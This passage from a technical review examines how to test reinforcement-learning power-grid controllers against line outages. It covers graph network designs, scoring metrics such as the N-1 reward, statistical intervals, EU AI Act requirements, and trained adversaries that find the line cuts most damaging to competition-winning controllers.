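$$\mathbf{h}_{u,k+1} = \sigma\Big(W_{\text{self}}\mathbf{h}_{u,k} + W_{\text{same}}\!\!\sum_{v \in \text{same}(u)}\!\!\mathbf{h}_{v,k} + W_{\text{other}}\!\!\sum_{v \in \text{other}(u)}\!\!\mathbf{h}_{v,k} + W_{\text{line}}\mathbf{h}_{\text{line},k} + \mathbf{b}\Big).$$

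The first sum covers objects on the same busbar, and the second covers those on the other busbar of the same substation. The $W_{\text{line}}$ term applies only to line ends and includes the far end of the line. The weights $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ can differ between rounds, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

If the asymmetry is the problem, it should disappear when everything in a substation is on one busbar, because the other busbar is then empty. The results fit this explanation. In the 46% of test cases with no split substation, the homogeneous network scored 94.2% and the heterogeneous one 95.3%. In cases with at least one split substation, they scored 54.8% and 64.1%.

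A second cause may be that, after several rounds of updates, neighbouring objects in the homogeneous network had much more similar lists, which makes them harder to tell apart. Shorter paths through the graph probably mattered less, because the extra links seldom reduced the greatest distance between two objects.

### Why completed days fell much less than accuracy

De Jong and colleagues also had the policies operate the grid through the test scenarios, one day at a time. Twice a day, an opponent disconnected a randomly chosen line for four hours, with at least an hour between outages. It chose from the six training lines in one version of the test and from lines 1 and 3 in the other. The table gives the percentage of days completed.

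| Controller | No outages | Trained outages | Held-out outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 59.8 | 46.6 | 54.2 |
| Greedy expert | 99.7 | 81.8 | 86.3 |
| N-1 expert | 100.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Plain network | 96.3 | 86.3 | 83.7 |
| Homogeneous graph | 95.4 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| Heterogeneous graph | 96.7 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Heterogeneous graph, trained on the held-out outages | – | – | 92.7 |

The plain network's accuracy fell by 42 points on the held-out outages, but its share of days completed fell by only 2.6 points. The heterogeneous network's share rose slightly. Without the top row, a reader might conclude that unfamiliar outages hardly matter.

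But the do-nothing baseline completed 54.2% of days with the held-out outages and 46.6% with the trained ones, so the held-out outages were easier. Both experts did better on them too. A rough correction is to calculate how much of the gap between doing nothing and a perfect score each policy closed. This share is $(c-d)/(100-d)$, where $c$ is the percentage of days the policy completed and $d$ is the do-nothing percentage. From the trained outages to the held-out ones, it falls from 74% to 64% for the plain network and from 77% to 74% for the heterogeneous one. The network trained on the held-out outages closed 84% of the gap. Unfamiliarity therefore did lower performance, though the raw percentages don't show it.

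The remaining loss is still small compared with the loss of accuracy, partly because the policy had to act during an outage less often in the operating test. Line 1 or 3 was out in every case of the accuracy test, while in the operating test a line was out for only eight hours of the day. For the other 16 hours, the policy ran on the intact grid it had trained on. It also acted only when a line reached 97% of its limit.

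Choosing a different action from the expert is also often harmless. De Jong and colleagues checked 2,500 validation cases with one of their heterogeneous networks. The network matched the expert 93% of the time when the most similar case in the data had the same expert action, but only 44% of the time when that case had a different one. Different expert actions in very similar situations suggest that more than one action would have worked. They also note that a few difficult days produce many unusual decisions, so mistakes on those days lower accuracy a lot but affect few days.

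The experts' method may also have helped. When the N-1 expert ran the intact grid, it checked each action against the loss of every line whose outage the greedy expert could handle, and these lines appear to include 1 and 3. If so, the networks learned from actions chosen partly to withstand the held-out outages, even though no network trained with those lines out.

Testing on single days is also lenient, because the connections return to the default every midnight. If days were independent, a policy that completes 88.0% of them would complete a full week 41% of the time, and one that completes 83.7% would do so 29% of the time.

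### Adding simulation to the network

The team then combined the networks with the simulator. The simplest variant simulates the policy's proposed action and does nothing if the action would raise the loading and leave it above the limit. The two hybrid variants also switch to one of the experts whenever a line is already over its limit. The table gives the percentage of days completed under held-out outages. Run times are averages per decision on a laptop-class processor, and those for the hybrids come from the 2024 study.

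| Variant | Plain network | Heterogeneous graph | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 83.7 | 88.0 | 0.6 ms plain, 3.8 ms graph |
| With a check of each action | 87.9 | 91.5 | 11 ms plain, 16 ms graph |
| With the check and the greedy expert | 93.2 | 94.7 | 33 ms (plain) |
| With the check and the N-1 expert | 94.5 | 95.4 | 93 ms (plain) |

The type of network matters less as a variant relies more on simulation. The heterogeneous network's lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.9. This makes sense because the simulator calculates flows for the grid as it stands, so it handles a missing line like any other change. Training on the right outages still helps. With the N-1 expert's help, the reference network completed 98.5% of days, three points more than its counterpart without that training.

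Alone, the greedy expert takes 0.68 seconds per decision and the N-1 expert 4.7 seconds, so the hybrids are on average 20 to 50 times faster. But a hybrid runs the full search exactly when a line is overloaded, and that decision takes about as long as it would with the expert alone. Even 4.7 seconds is short compared with a five-minute step, but this grid is small and has few actions to search.

Both hybrids completed more days than the experts they copy. De Jong and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They had removed the days when the expert failed, so the networks learned only from successful ones. The networks also tend to choose common actions, which may work in a wider range of situations than the expert's more specialised choices.

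None of this shows how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would cope with held-out outages, which the team names as a next step. Marchesini and colleagues argue in the MARL2Grid-TR paper that direct imitation is infeasible for topology control on larger grids, because even human operators can't solve the problem well enough to provide reliable examples.

### Does the better graph stay better?

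In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026), Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer used reinforcement learning to train ten graph versions and a plain neural network on a 14-substation grid. They used PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. The graph versions differed only in how they represented the grid, and each was trained five times.

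De Jong's two graphs ranked in the opposite order here. Controllers using the homogeneous graph, Grid2Op's default, completed 96.2% of the test episodes, compared with 93.3% for those using the heterogeneous graph. A still simpler graph, with one node per active busbar, gave the best result, 96.7%. The plain network averaged 92.9%, and its results varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

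A difference in design could explain the reversal. In de Jong's networks, each object's output depends only on the information that reaches it through the graph, so a missing link directly degrades that output. Degenkolb and colleagues average over all the objects and pass the result to an ordinary network, which chooses the action. That network can combine data from both busbars even if the graph doesn't link them. De Jong and colleagues had suggested that such extra layers might be why homogeneous graphs performed well in other studies.

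The 2026 comparison held out only scenarios, not outages, so it doesn't show which graph copes best with a missing line. In de Jong's study, a ranking on new scenarios was a poor predictor of performance with a missing line. One of the ten versions would be interesting to test on unseen outages because its graph has a node for each line and links that carry the line-outage distribution factors, which give the neural network an estimate of where the power would go after each outage. That version completed 94.8% of episodes.

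Graph networks have also been tested on held-out outages on much larger grids, although in a different task. *UNION*, by Park, Song and colleagues (2026), is a single model that proposes generator settings for seven grids, including the Korean transmission grid with 4,492 buses, with the goal of meeting demand cheaply within all limits. The team trained it with varying demand and then tested it on line and generator outages without retraining. They picked 20 line outages on each of four grids, spread evenly from lightly to heavily loaded lines so that the test wasn't limited to easy cases. They left out two generator outages for which the reference calculation found no solution.

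On the two largest grids, the final settings respected every limit in all the outage tests, and the cost was within 1% of the reference. The final settings come from a three-step process. The neural network proposes settings, a solver calculates the flows with the line or generator missing, and a repair step adjusts the generators if a limit is broken. On the 118-bus grid with a generator out, UNION and two competing models all reached valid settings in 70.07% of cases. The identical figure suggests that the repair step had run out of useful adjustments, whichever model proposed the settings.

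UNION makes one-off calculations and doesn't change the topology or operate a grid over time. It was also trained on all seven grids, so its results provide no evidence about how it would perform on an unseen grid.

### Unseen energy mixes in the 2020 competition

In the adaptability track of the 2020 competition, the organisers planned to keep the test mixes within the training range of 10% to 30% renewables. Marot and colleagues report test mixes with 17%, 22%, 27% and 32% renewables, so the last was slightly outside that range.

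At least one entrant completed each weekly scenario with 17% or 22% renewables. In seven of the 24 test scenarios, all with 27% or 32% renewables, every entrant failed. Because 27% is well inside the training range, a failure to extrapolate would not explain the failures at that level. Marot and colleagues concluded that three of the seven were impossible because they began with many overloaded lines, and two of those three were at 27%. They considered the other four, all at 32%, difficult but possible. The main difficulty in those four was moving a large amount of renewable power away from one substation.

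As renewables increased, the scenarios became both less familiar and harder, and the results can't separate the two effects. A controller trained at 32% renewables would have helped separate them, as the reference network did for the held-out lines.

The winning entry scored 51.06, where 80 means finishing every scenario. A program with no learned policy came second with 49.32. It simulated the actions on an ordered list of 200 and chose from those. Here too, simulation performed well under conditions new to the learned policies.

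The competition also showed how a hidden test can become less reliable with repeated use. Before the final test, teams could submit as often as they liked and learn how long their controller had survived in each validation scenario. One team that did well in this phase lost about 10 points on the final set, although both sets came from the same distribution. Marot and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. To guard against the same problem when testing on outages, developers can reserve a third group of lines and leave it unused until the design is final.

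### What the public benchmarks hold out

RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR provide standard tasks on Grid2Op, but their published results don't test held-out outages. Four of RL2Grid's seven base grids have an opponent. The 14-bus grid, where the learned policies do best, has none. PPO survived 99% of the episode there, helped by a rule that does nothing while the lines are below 95% of their limits. On the 36-bus grid with an opponent, the best PPO version survived 29%.

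These RL2Grid scores are averages over training episodes, so they measure how well an algorithm learns a task, which is the benchmark's main purpose, but not how well it generalises. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend that future versions replace random outages with either all possible single failures or an adversary designed for the method under test.

MARL2Grid-TR reports results on two years of test data. On the 14-bus grid, again without an opponent, the best team of agents survived 79% of the time, compared with roughly 84% in training. On the 118-bus grid, which does have an opponent, the agents trained on data from February only. A single PPO controller that adjusts generators and batteries survived 67% of the time in the two-year test, compared with 29% for doing nothing. This split is harder than usual if the test years include the other seasons, but it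 is still a split by time and doesn't show what happens when a line goes out that never went out in training. Marchesini and colleagues also call for tests of N-1 security and of rare but critical contingencies.

Researchers can create the missing split, because a Grid2Op opponent picks its targets from a list of lines and the list can differ between training and testing. For example, a tester could divide the ten attackable lines of the 2020 robustness track into five pairs, train on four pairs and test on the fifth, then rotate until every pair has been held out once. With five random seeds, this takes 25 training runs, plus five for a reference controller trained on all ten lines. Lines that serve the same function should go into the same pair.

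## Measuring performance under attack

After choosing the attacks and held-out outages, a tester has to decide what to measure. Most studies measure survival, but the same runs can produce very different survival figures. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a PPO policy on a 14-substation grid, then trained a small decision tree to copy it. They tested both without attacks on 100 held-out episodes of up to three weeks each.

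| Controller | Episodes reaching one week | Episodes completed (three weeks) | Mean survival | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 26 | 3 | 26% | 18% |
| PPO policy | 72 | 37 | 64% | 75% |
| Decision tree | 85 | 59 | 78% | 100% |

The PPO policy's survival is 72%, 37%, 64% or 75%, depending on the column. The mean includes partial survival, so doing nothing scores 26% although it finished only three episodes. The decision tree completed 59 episodes, and its median is already at the maximum, so completing 99 would not change it. The share of completed episodes is the easiest figure to interpret, as long as the tester also states the episode length.

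None of these figures reflects the size of a blackout, because an episode ends whether one small town loses power or the whole grid does.

### Loading, cost and speed

Survival also doesn't measure how close the grid came to failing. In one completed episode, the decision tree briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. A tester should therefore report the highest loading and how long lines stayed above their limits, since a short peak may do less harm than a small overload that lasts until the line trips.

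Peak loading may not reveal other kinds of trouble. Krame Kadurha and colleagues recorded 58 failures of the full controller in their 764 runs. In 51 of them, the simulator found no valid power flow or hit a similar error, and in the other seven, the generators could not make the required changes in output. Those seven runs ended with a median of 79 MW of room left to reduce output, compared with 151 MW in completed runs. Peak loading did not show the same pattern.

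Operating cost covers energy losses and payments for redispatch. It can be compared fairly only between controllers that survive equally long, because redispatch payments stop after a blackout. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, also divide the total reward by the number of actions to identify controllers that keep the grid running only by switching equipment far more often.

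The slowest decision matters more than the average when measuring computing time. In the 2026 challenge, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and its slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within a five-minute step.

### The L2RPN score

The L2RPN score combines survival and cost in one number. The 2020 organisers added up the operating cost of each scenario and converted it to a scale from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scores −100, matching the do-nothing baseline scores 0, and completing the scenario scores 80. A controller can earn up to 20 more points by reducing the operating cost further. The leaderboard showed the average over 24 week-long scenarios, two from each month.

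Marot and colleagues report that no team earned any of the points for lower cost, so in practice the 2020 scores measured little besides survival. Even so, a score can't be converted into a completion rate. Baidu's winning entry in the robustness track scored 59.26, or 74% of the 80 points available for survival. But every entry failed nine of the 24 scenarios, so the winner completed at most 15, or 63%. Those 15 would add 50 points to its average, and the other nine or so points must have come from outlasting the baseline in scenarios the entry failed. The average also doesn't show that almost all of the nine unfinished scenarios were in winter, when demand is higher.

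A controller that fails more often can also score higher. Suppose controller A completes 23 scenarios and blacks out immediately in one, while controller B completes 22 and does no better than the baseline in two. A averages 72.5 and B 73.3. Marot and colleagues found the scale too harsh near zero, where a difference of a few steps could lower a controller's score by up to 20 points.

The 2026 challenge changed the formula. A scenario's score is now

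$$0.8\,C_{\text{op}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{lc}},$$

where $C_{\text{op}}$ measures operating cost, including the cost of a blackout, and $C_{\text{lc}}$ rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. Both can range from −100 to 100. For $C_{\text{op}}$, 80 is now the result of a policy that only reconnects lines, on a grid where overloaded lines never trip. Completing a scenario therefore no longer guarantees 80.

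As a result, a controller can complete more scenarios but score lower. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 184 of 208 validation scenarios with a score of 72.93, then 189 of 208 final-test scenarios with a score of 64.39. The team has not yet found the cause. Publishing the completion rate and both parts of the score separately would at least show how much each part contributed to the 8.5-point drop.

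### Withstanding the next loss or recovering from it

A controller can survive an attack in two ways. It has preventive robustness if the grid, in its current state, would withstand the next loss of a line without any response. It has corrective robustness if it can bring the grid back within its limits after the loss.

In the three-line corridor from the first section, a controller that keeps the flow at 240 MW is preventively robust. A controller that keeps it at 270 MW is not, but it can still recover if it redispatches 30 MW within about 15 minutes. Prevention costs money even in weeks without an attack, while correction does so only after a line is lost. But correction requires the right action at short notice, perhaps in a state the policy has never encountered, and it doesn't help if the next line trips immediately.

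To measure corrective robustness, a tester can save the state of the grid at regular intervals. From each saved state, the tester disconnects each attackable line in turn and lets the controller respond until the line returns to service. The outage counts as corrected if no customer loses supply and the overloads end before any other line trips. Repeating the test with the do-nothing baseline shows how many outages need no corrective action.

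This takes a lot of simulation. Simulating a four-hour outage of each of ten lines from every step of a week would take 967,680 steps. Starting the outages once every four hours takes 20,160 steps, still ten times the length of the original scenario.

### The N-1 reward

Omnes and colleagues designed the N-1 reward to measure preventive robustness. At each step $t$, the evaluator simulates the loss of each of the $n$ attackable lines, one at a time, before the controller can respond. The stability score $S_{i,t}$ is 1 if losing line $i$ would overload no line, and 0 otherwise.

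The $n$ scores then have to become one number. A plain average treats every outage alike, although an attacker would choose the worst. Taking the minimum reflects the attacker's choice, but gives the same zero to a grid with one dangerous outage and a grid with ten. Omnes and colleagues chose a compromise. They sort the scores from lowest to highest, $S_{(1),t} \le \dots \le S_{(n),t}$, and give the lowest scores the largest weights:

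$$R_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, S_{(j),t}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\Big(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{n-1}\Big).$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, all the weights are equal and the reward is proportional to the plain average. If $\lambda$ is very large, only the lowest score counts. The team set $\lambda$ so that the worst 20% of outages carry 95% of the total weight.

With ten lines, the worst 20% is two lines. Each weight is $q = e^{-\lambda/9}$ times the one before it, so the condition is

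$$\frac{1+q}{1+q+\dots+q^9} = \frac{1-q^2}{1-q^{10}} = 0.95 .$$

Since $q^{10}$ is tiny, $q^2$ is about 0.05, which gives $q \approx 0.224$ and $\lambda \approx 13.5$. If $k$ outages would cause an overload, the $k$ largest weights are multiplied by zero. The weights that remain add up to

$$\frac{q^k - q^{10}}{1-q^{10}} \approx q^k$$

of the maximum. The table compares the three ways of combining the scores, as percentages of the maximum.

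| Outages that would cause an overload | Plain average | N-1 reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 of 10 | 90 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 of 10 | 70 | 1 | 0 |

The N-1 reward is much closer to the worst-case measure than to the average. Fixing the last dangerous outage adds 78 points, while reducing the number of dangerous outages from five to two adds only about five points.

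Averaging over time loses more information. A controller with one dangerous outage throughout the week averages 22%, the same as one that is fully secure for 22% of the week and has ten dangerous outages for the rest. Publishing how often the grid had zero, one, two or more dangerous outages would distinguish these cases. The stability score also ignores severity, so an overload of 1% counts the same as one that trips a line immediately.

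The scoring also needs to count every step after a blackout as zero. Otherwise, a controller that fails before the evening peak scores higher because its average leaves out the hours that would have lowered it.

### What the N-1 reward showed

Omnes and colleagues calculated the reward for several competition entries on the 24 test scenarios. They ran the entries without an opponent because the measure already simulates every attack. Baidu's controller, which they call rl_agnet, was clearly ahead throughout the week and had the highest mean in almost every scenario. An outage of any of the ten lines was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the simple rule that only reconnects lines, so its lead did not come from protecting a few lines at the expense of the rest.

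On the N-1 reward, Huawei's controller, binbinchen, did far worse than its competition results suggested. It had no substantial lead over the reconnection rule except on some nights, although with an opponent present it had scored 52.42, compared with 10.76 for the rule.

Omnes and colleagues think that binbinchen relies mostly on correction, which the N-1 reward does not measure. This explanation is plausible, but they left measuring corrective robustness for later work. Most L2RPN entries also follow a rule of doing nothing on calm steps, which leaves little opportunity to prepare, although it evidently did not stop rl_agnet from preparing.

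Every controller's reward tended to fall as demand rose, and in several high-demand scenarios no controller stayed secure for long. A fair comparison therefore requires testing each controller on the same hours of the same scenarios.

Omnes and colleagues also report that the confidence intervals on their overload probabilities are less than 0.001 wide, because of the large number of observations. This is too optimistic, because one run of each scenario gives at most 48,384 steps. Even if these were independent, the interval around a probability of 10% would be about 0.005 wide. They are far from independent, because the grid hardly changes from one five-minute step to the next. Calculating one figure per week and basing the interval on the 24 weekly figures is safer. If those figures have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the interval extends about four points either side of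 the mean.

### How many episodes are enough

A completion rate also needs an interval. If a controller completes a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent scenarios, the Wilson interval, which works well even for shares near 100%, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the 189 of 208 scenarios in the 2026 final test, it runs from 86% to 94%. A controller that completed 20 of 24 scenarios, the number in the 2020 test, would have an interval from 64% to 93%.

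A controller can survive every episode of a small test and still have a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of surviving 20 episodes in a row is $(1-f)^{20}$. This chance is 5% when $f$ is 13.9%, so 20 straight survivals rule out only failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 straight survivals, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

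These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling scenarios and attacks from the tested distribution. They do not apply to another grid or another attacker, however many episodes the tester runs.

### Comparing controllers on the same scenarios

Running two controllers on the same scenarios with the same random seeds removes much of the noise from the comparison, because both face the same demand and weather. The tester can then count the scenarios that only one controller completed.

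Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that removing either the look-ahead for planned outages or a set of substation actions that their controller generates on the spot reduced completed runs from 706 to 689. The evidence is stronger for the look-ahead because removing it changed the results more consistently. Without it, the controller failed 23 scenarios it had previously completed and completed six it had failed, compared with 42 and 25 without the substation actions.

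The exact McNemar test uses only the scenarios whose result changed. If a part makes no difference, a scenario is equally likely to be lost or gained. A split of 23 to 6 is unlikely by chance ($p = 0.002$), while 42 to 25 is borderline ($p = 0.050$). Treating the 706 and 689 completed runs as separate samples would give a $p$ of about 0.12 for both parts, and the tester would miss the clear benefit of the look-ahead.

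The team reports a benefit at the 5% level for six of the nine parts they removed. However, testing nine parts makes a false positive more likely. Only three of the six pass under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by nine.

Small paired tests can mislead. During the validation phase, an alternative controller setting beat the existing one by 16.5 points on ten scenarios, enough to pass the team's significance rule. On the 208 validation scenarios, it raised the score by only 0.78 points, a difference small enough to be noise. In the final phase, it scored 4.2 points lower than the existing setting on ten scenarios.

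### Seeds and worst cases

Training adds randomness, because networks that start from different random weights can become different policies. In the graph comparison by Degenkolb and colleagues, the plain network's results varied so much over five training runs that a rough 95% interval for its average extends eight points either side. It scored less than four points below the best graph, a gap that could be chance. Reports should give the result of every training run. When a study trains only one policy, its results describe that policy and not the training method.

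Repeating each scenario with several attack seeds shows how much depends on which line the opponent happened to choose. But these repeats share the same demand, so they are not independent. If the results of runs on the same scenario have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ runs in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 24 scenarios, ten attack seeds each and a correlation of 0.5, the 240 runs are worth about 44.

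Even a complete retest can change the result. The official score of binbinchen was 46.89, 5.5 points lower than in the test by Omnes and colleagues. That difference is larger than the gap between the official scores of the second- and fourth-placed entries, which was less than four points.

An attacker needs only one weak spot, so the report should also list each failure with its scenario, the attacked line, the demand at the time and the cause of the blackout. A table of failure rates by line shows whether failures are concentrated on a few lines. The average score over the worst 10% of scenarios is steadier than the single lowest score, which is a poor basis for comparison because it tends to fall as the number of runs grows.

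### The EU AI Act and the ISO standard

European law will require some grid controllers to be robust, but it does not define a passing score. Article 15 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its environment, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to do so. They must also withstand outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy and how they measured it, but the article does not require this for robustness.

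A forced line outage seems to count as a fault in the controller's environment, whoever caused it. If the attacker chose the line because the controller handles its loss badly, the rule about exploiting vulnerabilities may also apply. Tests on held-out outages are relevant too, because *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, associates non-adversarial robustness with changes between training and test data.

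Systems used in critical infrastructure are on the high-risk list, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, but not every grid program will qualify. Classification can depend on whether a system is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, limits this term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those that only optimise performance. A controller meant to prevent blackouts would probably qualify, while one meant only to reduce energy losses might not.

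These rules will not apply to high-risk uses of this kind until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. A system that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the law, but by October the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness is still a draft, dated January 2027 on *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

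The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes formal methods for proving that a property holds for every input in a defined range. One such property is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. Another is reachability, whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states, such as a blackout. According to the standard, statistics can demonstrate robustness but only formal analysis can prove it, so completing 189 of 208 sample scenarios is a demonstration rather than a proof.

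Tjhay and colleagues devised measures of both properties for grid controllers. For stability, they count how often disturbed measurements change the controller's action, and for reachability, they count the steps before the grid fails. Their stability measure does not suit line attacks, because a controller often should change its action when a line has actually been disconnected. They note that the ISO standard provides no performance metrics for its properties, and they leave choosing pass thresholds to future work.

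Testers therefore have to set their own pass mark, ideally before they see the results. It should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval, since a small test can produce a high completion rate by luck. If the lower end must reach 90%, then 189 of 208 is not enough, because the interval starts at 86%. The controller would have had to complete 196.

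## Training an attacker to find damaging outages

The competition opponents choose lines by a fixed rule, whichever controller they face. To find the outages that most damage a particular controller's performance, a tester could try every possible attack. With ten attackable lines, testing every single-line outage at one moment takes only ten simulations. Over a week with one attack a day, however, there are $10^7$ possible sequences of lines. At one second per simulated week, running them all would take almost four months, and the tester would have to start again for every scenario and every new version of the controller. If the attacker can also choose when each attack starts, the 288 steps in a day give 2,880 combinations of line and starting time, and roughly $10^{24}$ possible sequences over the week.

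A sequence of outages can do damage that none of them would do alone, so testing each outage separately is no substitute for testing sequences. For example, the controller might respond to the first outage by splitting a substation, which removes the overload but sends more power through another line. If the attacker then cuts that line, the grid may fail, even though it would have survived either outage alone.

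### The attacker's decision process

A tester can train a second policy to learn by trial and error which line cuts do the most harm, without listing every sequence of cuts. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) modelled the attacker's task as a separate Markov decision process. They froze the controller's policy $\pi_\theta$ and treated the controller as part of the attacker's environment.

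The attacker observes the same things as the controller. Its action $a'_t$ is to cut one line from a fixed list, and its reward is the negative of the controller's, $r'_t = -r_t$. If the cut changes the grid from $s_t$ to $\tilde{s}_t$, the controller sees $\tilde{s}_t$ and acts, and the grid moves on. For the attacker, the probability of the next state is therefore

$$P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a'_t) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde{s}_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid \tilde{s}_t, a).$$

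Because $\theta$ is fixed, this is an ordinary decision process, and a standard algorithm can train the attacker. Pan and colleagues used PPO. Training requires running the controller many times, but not access to its internals.

The training set-up determines what kind of attack the attacker finds. In this version of the L2RPN task, the controller earns a positive reward for every step the grid runs and nothing after a blackout, so the attacker does best by causing a blackout early, regardless of how many customers lose power. Pan and colleagues also discount rewards by 0.99 per step, so rewards 50 steps ahead count for about 60% of their full value and those 250 steps ahead for 8%. An attacker trained this way gains little from preparing a blackout a day in advance.

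The attacker chooses which line to attack but not when, because it attacks at fixed intervals and its list of actions contains only lines. To let it wait for the evening peak, a tester has to add a "wait" action. The attacker then also needs to observe its remaining budget and the time until it may attack again. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to it could have different consequences.

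A blackout proves that the controller has a weakness, but a controller that survives may simply have faced a badly trained attacker. Omnes and colleagues argue that a controller robust to the optimal opponent is robust to all the others. This holds only if the opponent is optimal against that particular controller, and PPO doesn't guarantee finding such an opponent. If the attacker may attack only once and has ten lines to choose from, testers can partly check its training with little computation. They can simulate an attack on each line from each starting point to find the most damaging one, then count how often the trained attacker picks it.

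### Attacks on two competition winners

Researchers had trained attackers on power grids before this experiment. *Real-Time Risky Fault-Chain Search using Time-Varying Graph RNNs* (2025) cites 2017 work by Yan, He, Zhong and Tang, who used Q-learning, another reinforcement-learning method, to study sequential attacks on a grid's topology. The 2021 experiment was new in its target, a learned grid controller. In *Automating Power Networks*, a workshop version of the study, Pan, Lee and Zhang call their results the first evidence that learned attackers work against such controllers.

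The main targets were two agents that won competitions in 2020. The KAIST agent won the spring competition, which had no opponent, and Baidu's PARL agent won the one later that year. Pan and colleagues let each attacker cut one line every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the grid's lines. Episodes lasted up to 864 steps, or three days. For comparison, they also ran an attacker that chose lines uniformly at random and one that favoured heavily loaded lines. The table gives the mean number of steps each agent survived over ten scenarios, with the score in brackets where they calculated one.

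| Attacker | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 (73.8) | 738 (41.2) | 864 |
| Random | 343 (19.0) | 55 (−67.6) | 104 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 (18.9) | 44 (−69.7) | 155 |
| Learned | 160 (−15.4) | 35 (−80.8) | 7 |

The learned attacker did the most damage in all three cases. PARL completed every scenario without an attacker but lasted an average of 35 minutes under attack. In one example on the small grid, the attacker cut the line between substations 2 and 3, which overloaded three other lines, while a random cut typically overloaded none.

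Baidu's entry in the robustness track had also earned the best N-1 reward in the tests by Omnes and colleagues. A controller can evidently have a good average on that measure and still be vulnerable to a single dangerous outage, which is enough for this attacker to succeed.

Zero on this scale is the score for doing nothing on a grid that nobody attacks, so KAIST's −80.8 doesn't mean that it did worse than doing nothing under the same attacks. Pan and colleagues don't report how a do-nothing controller scores under attack, which makes it hard to tell how much the controllers contributed once the attacks began.

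### Attackers trained on a different controller

A real attacker may not be able to run the operator's controller thousands of times. Pan and colleagues therefore distinguish full-access attacks, in which the attacker trains against its actual target, from transferred attacks, in which it trains against a substitute and then attacks the target without further training. (They call these white-box and black-box attacks.)

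They tested transfer between three controllers: KAIST, NANYANG (the third-placed spring entry) and D3QN (a weak baseline). They trained three attackers on each controller, ran each attacker three times against each target and kept the lowest result. The table shows steps survived, with scores in brackets.

| Attacker trained on | Attacking KAIST | Attacking NANYANG | Attacking D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
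| No attack | 790 (47.9) | 451 (2.7) | 128 (−80.5) |
| KAIST | 18 (−81.7) | 98 (−64.9) | 27 (−91.2) |
| NANYANG | 118 (−49.2) | 186 (−50.6) | 27 (−92.2) |
| D3QN | 444 (−23.1) | 409 (−6.8) | 25 (−94.1) |

The attackers trained on KAIST, the controller that performed best without attacks, did severe damage to all three controllers. Those trained on D3QN barely shortened NANYANG's runs. One likely reason is that D3QN fails quickly even without an attack, so an attacker learns little from it about which line cuts do the most damage.

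The NANYANG controller lasted 186 steps against attackers trained on it, but only 98 against those trained on KAIST. Pan and colleagues describe full access to the controller as an upper bound on the strength of learned attackers. The attackers trained on KAIST exceeded that bound, so training against NANYANG must have stopped short of the most damaging attack. A tester should therefore also use attackers trained on other controllers, and report the worst result from any of them.

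Pan and colleagues conclude that hiding a controller's code is not a sufficient defence. This follows directly from the table, at least for an attacker who knows the grid. They also conclude that the attackers learned which lines are critical instead of exploiting the quirks of one controller. That is plausible, but if a cut is dangerous whichever controller is running, its success may be better evidence about the grid than about the controller.

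They also point out that KAIST, which had the best score when undisturbed, did worse than NANYANG under some attacks. The clearest reversal is against attackers trained on KAIST itself, which put KAIST at a disadvantage: it lasts 18 steps and NANYANG lasts 98. When each faces attackers trained on the other, KAIST lasts 118 steps and NANYANG 98. Against attackers trained on D3QN, which favour neither, KAIST lasts slightly longer but NANYANG has the better score.

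The comparison is fairer to NANYANG if each controller is judged by its worst result against any of the trained attackers, since a determined attacker would choose the most damaging one. NANYANG's worst result is 98 steps, or 22% of its undisturbed survival, and KAIST's is 18 steps, or 2%. So KAIST's large lead in undisturbed conditions gave it no reliable advantage under attack, though there is little evidence that NANYANG is generally more robust. Pan and colleagues suggest that NANYANG may benefit from combining two agents and taking whichever agent's action has the higher expected reward.

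### Frequency or choice of line

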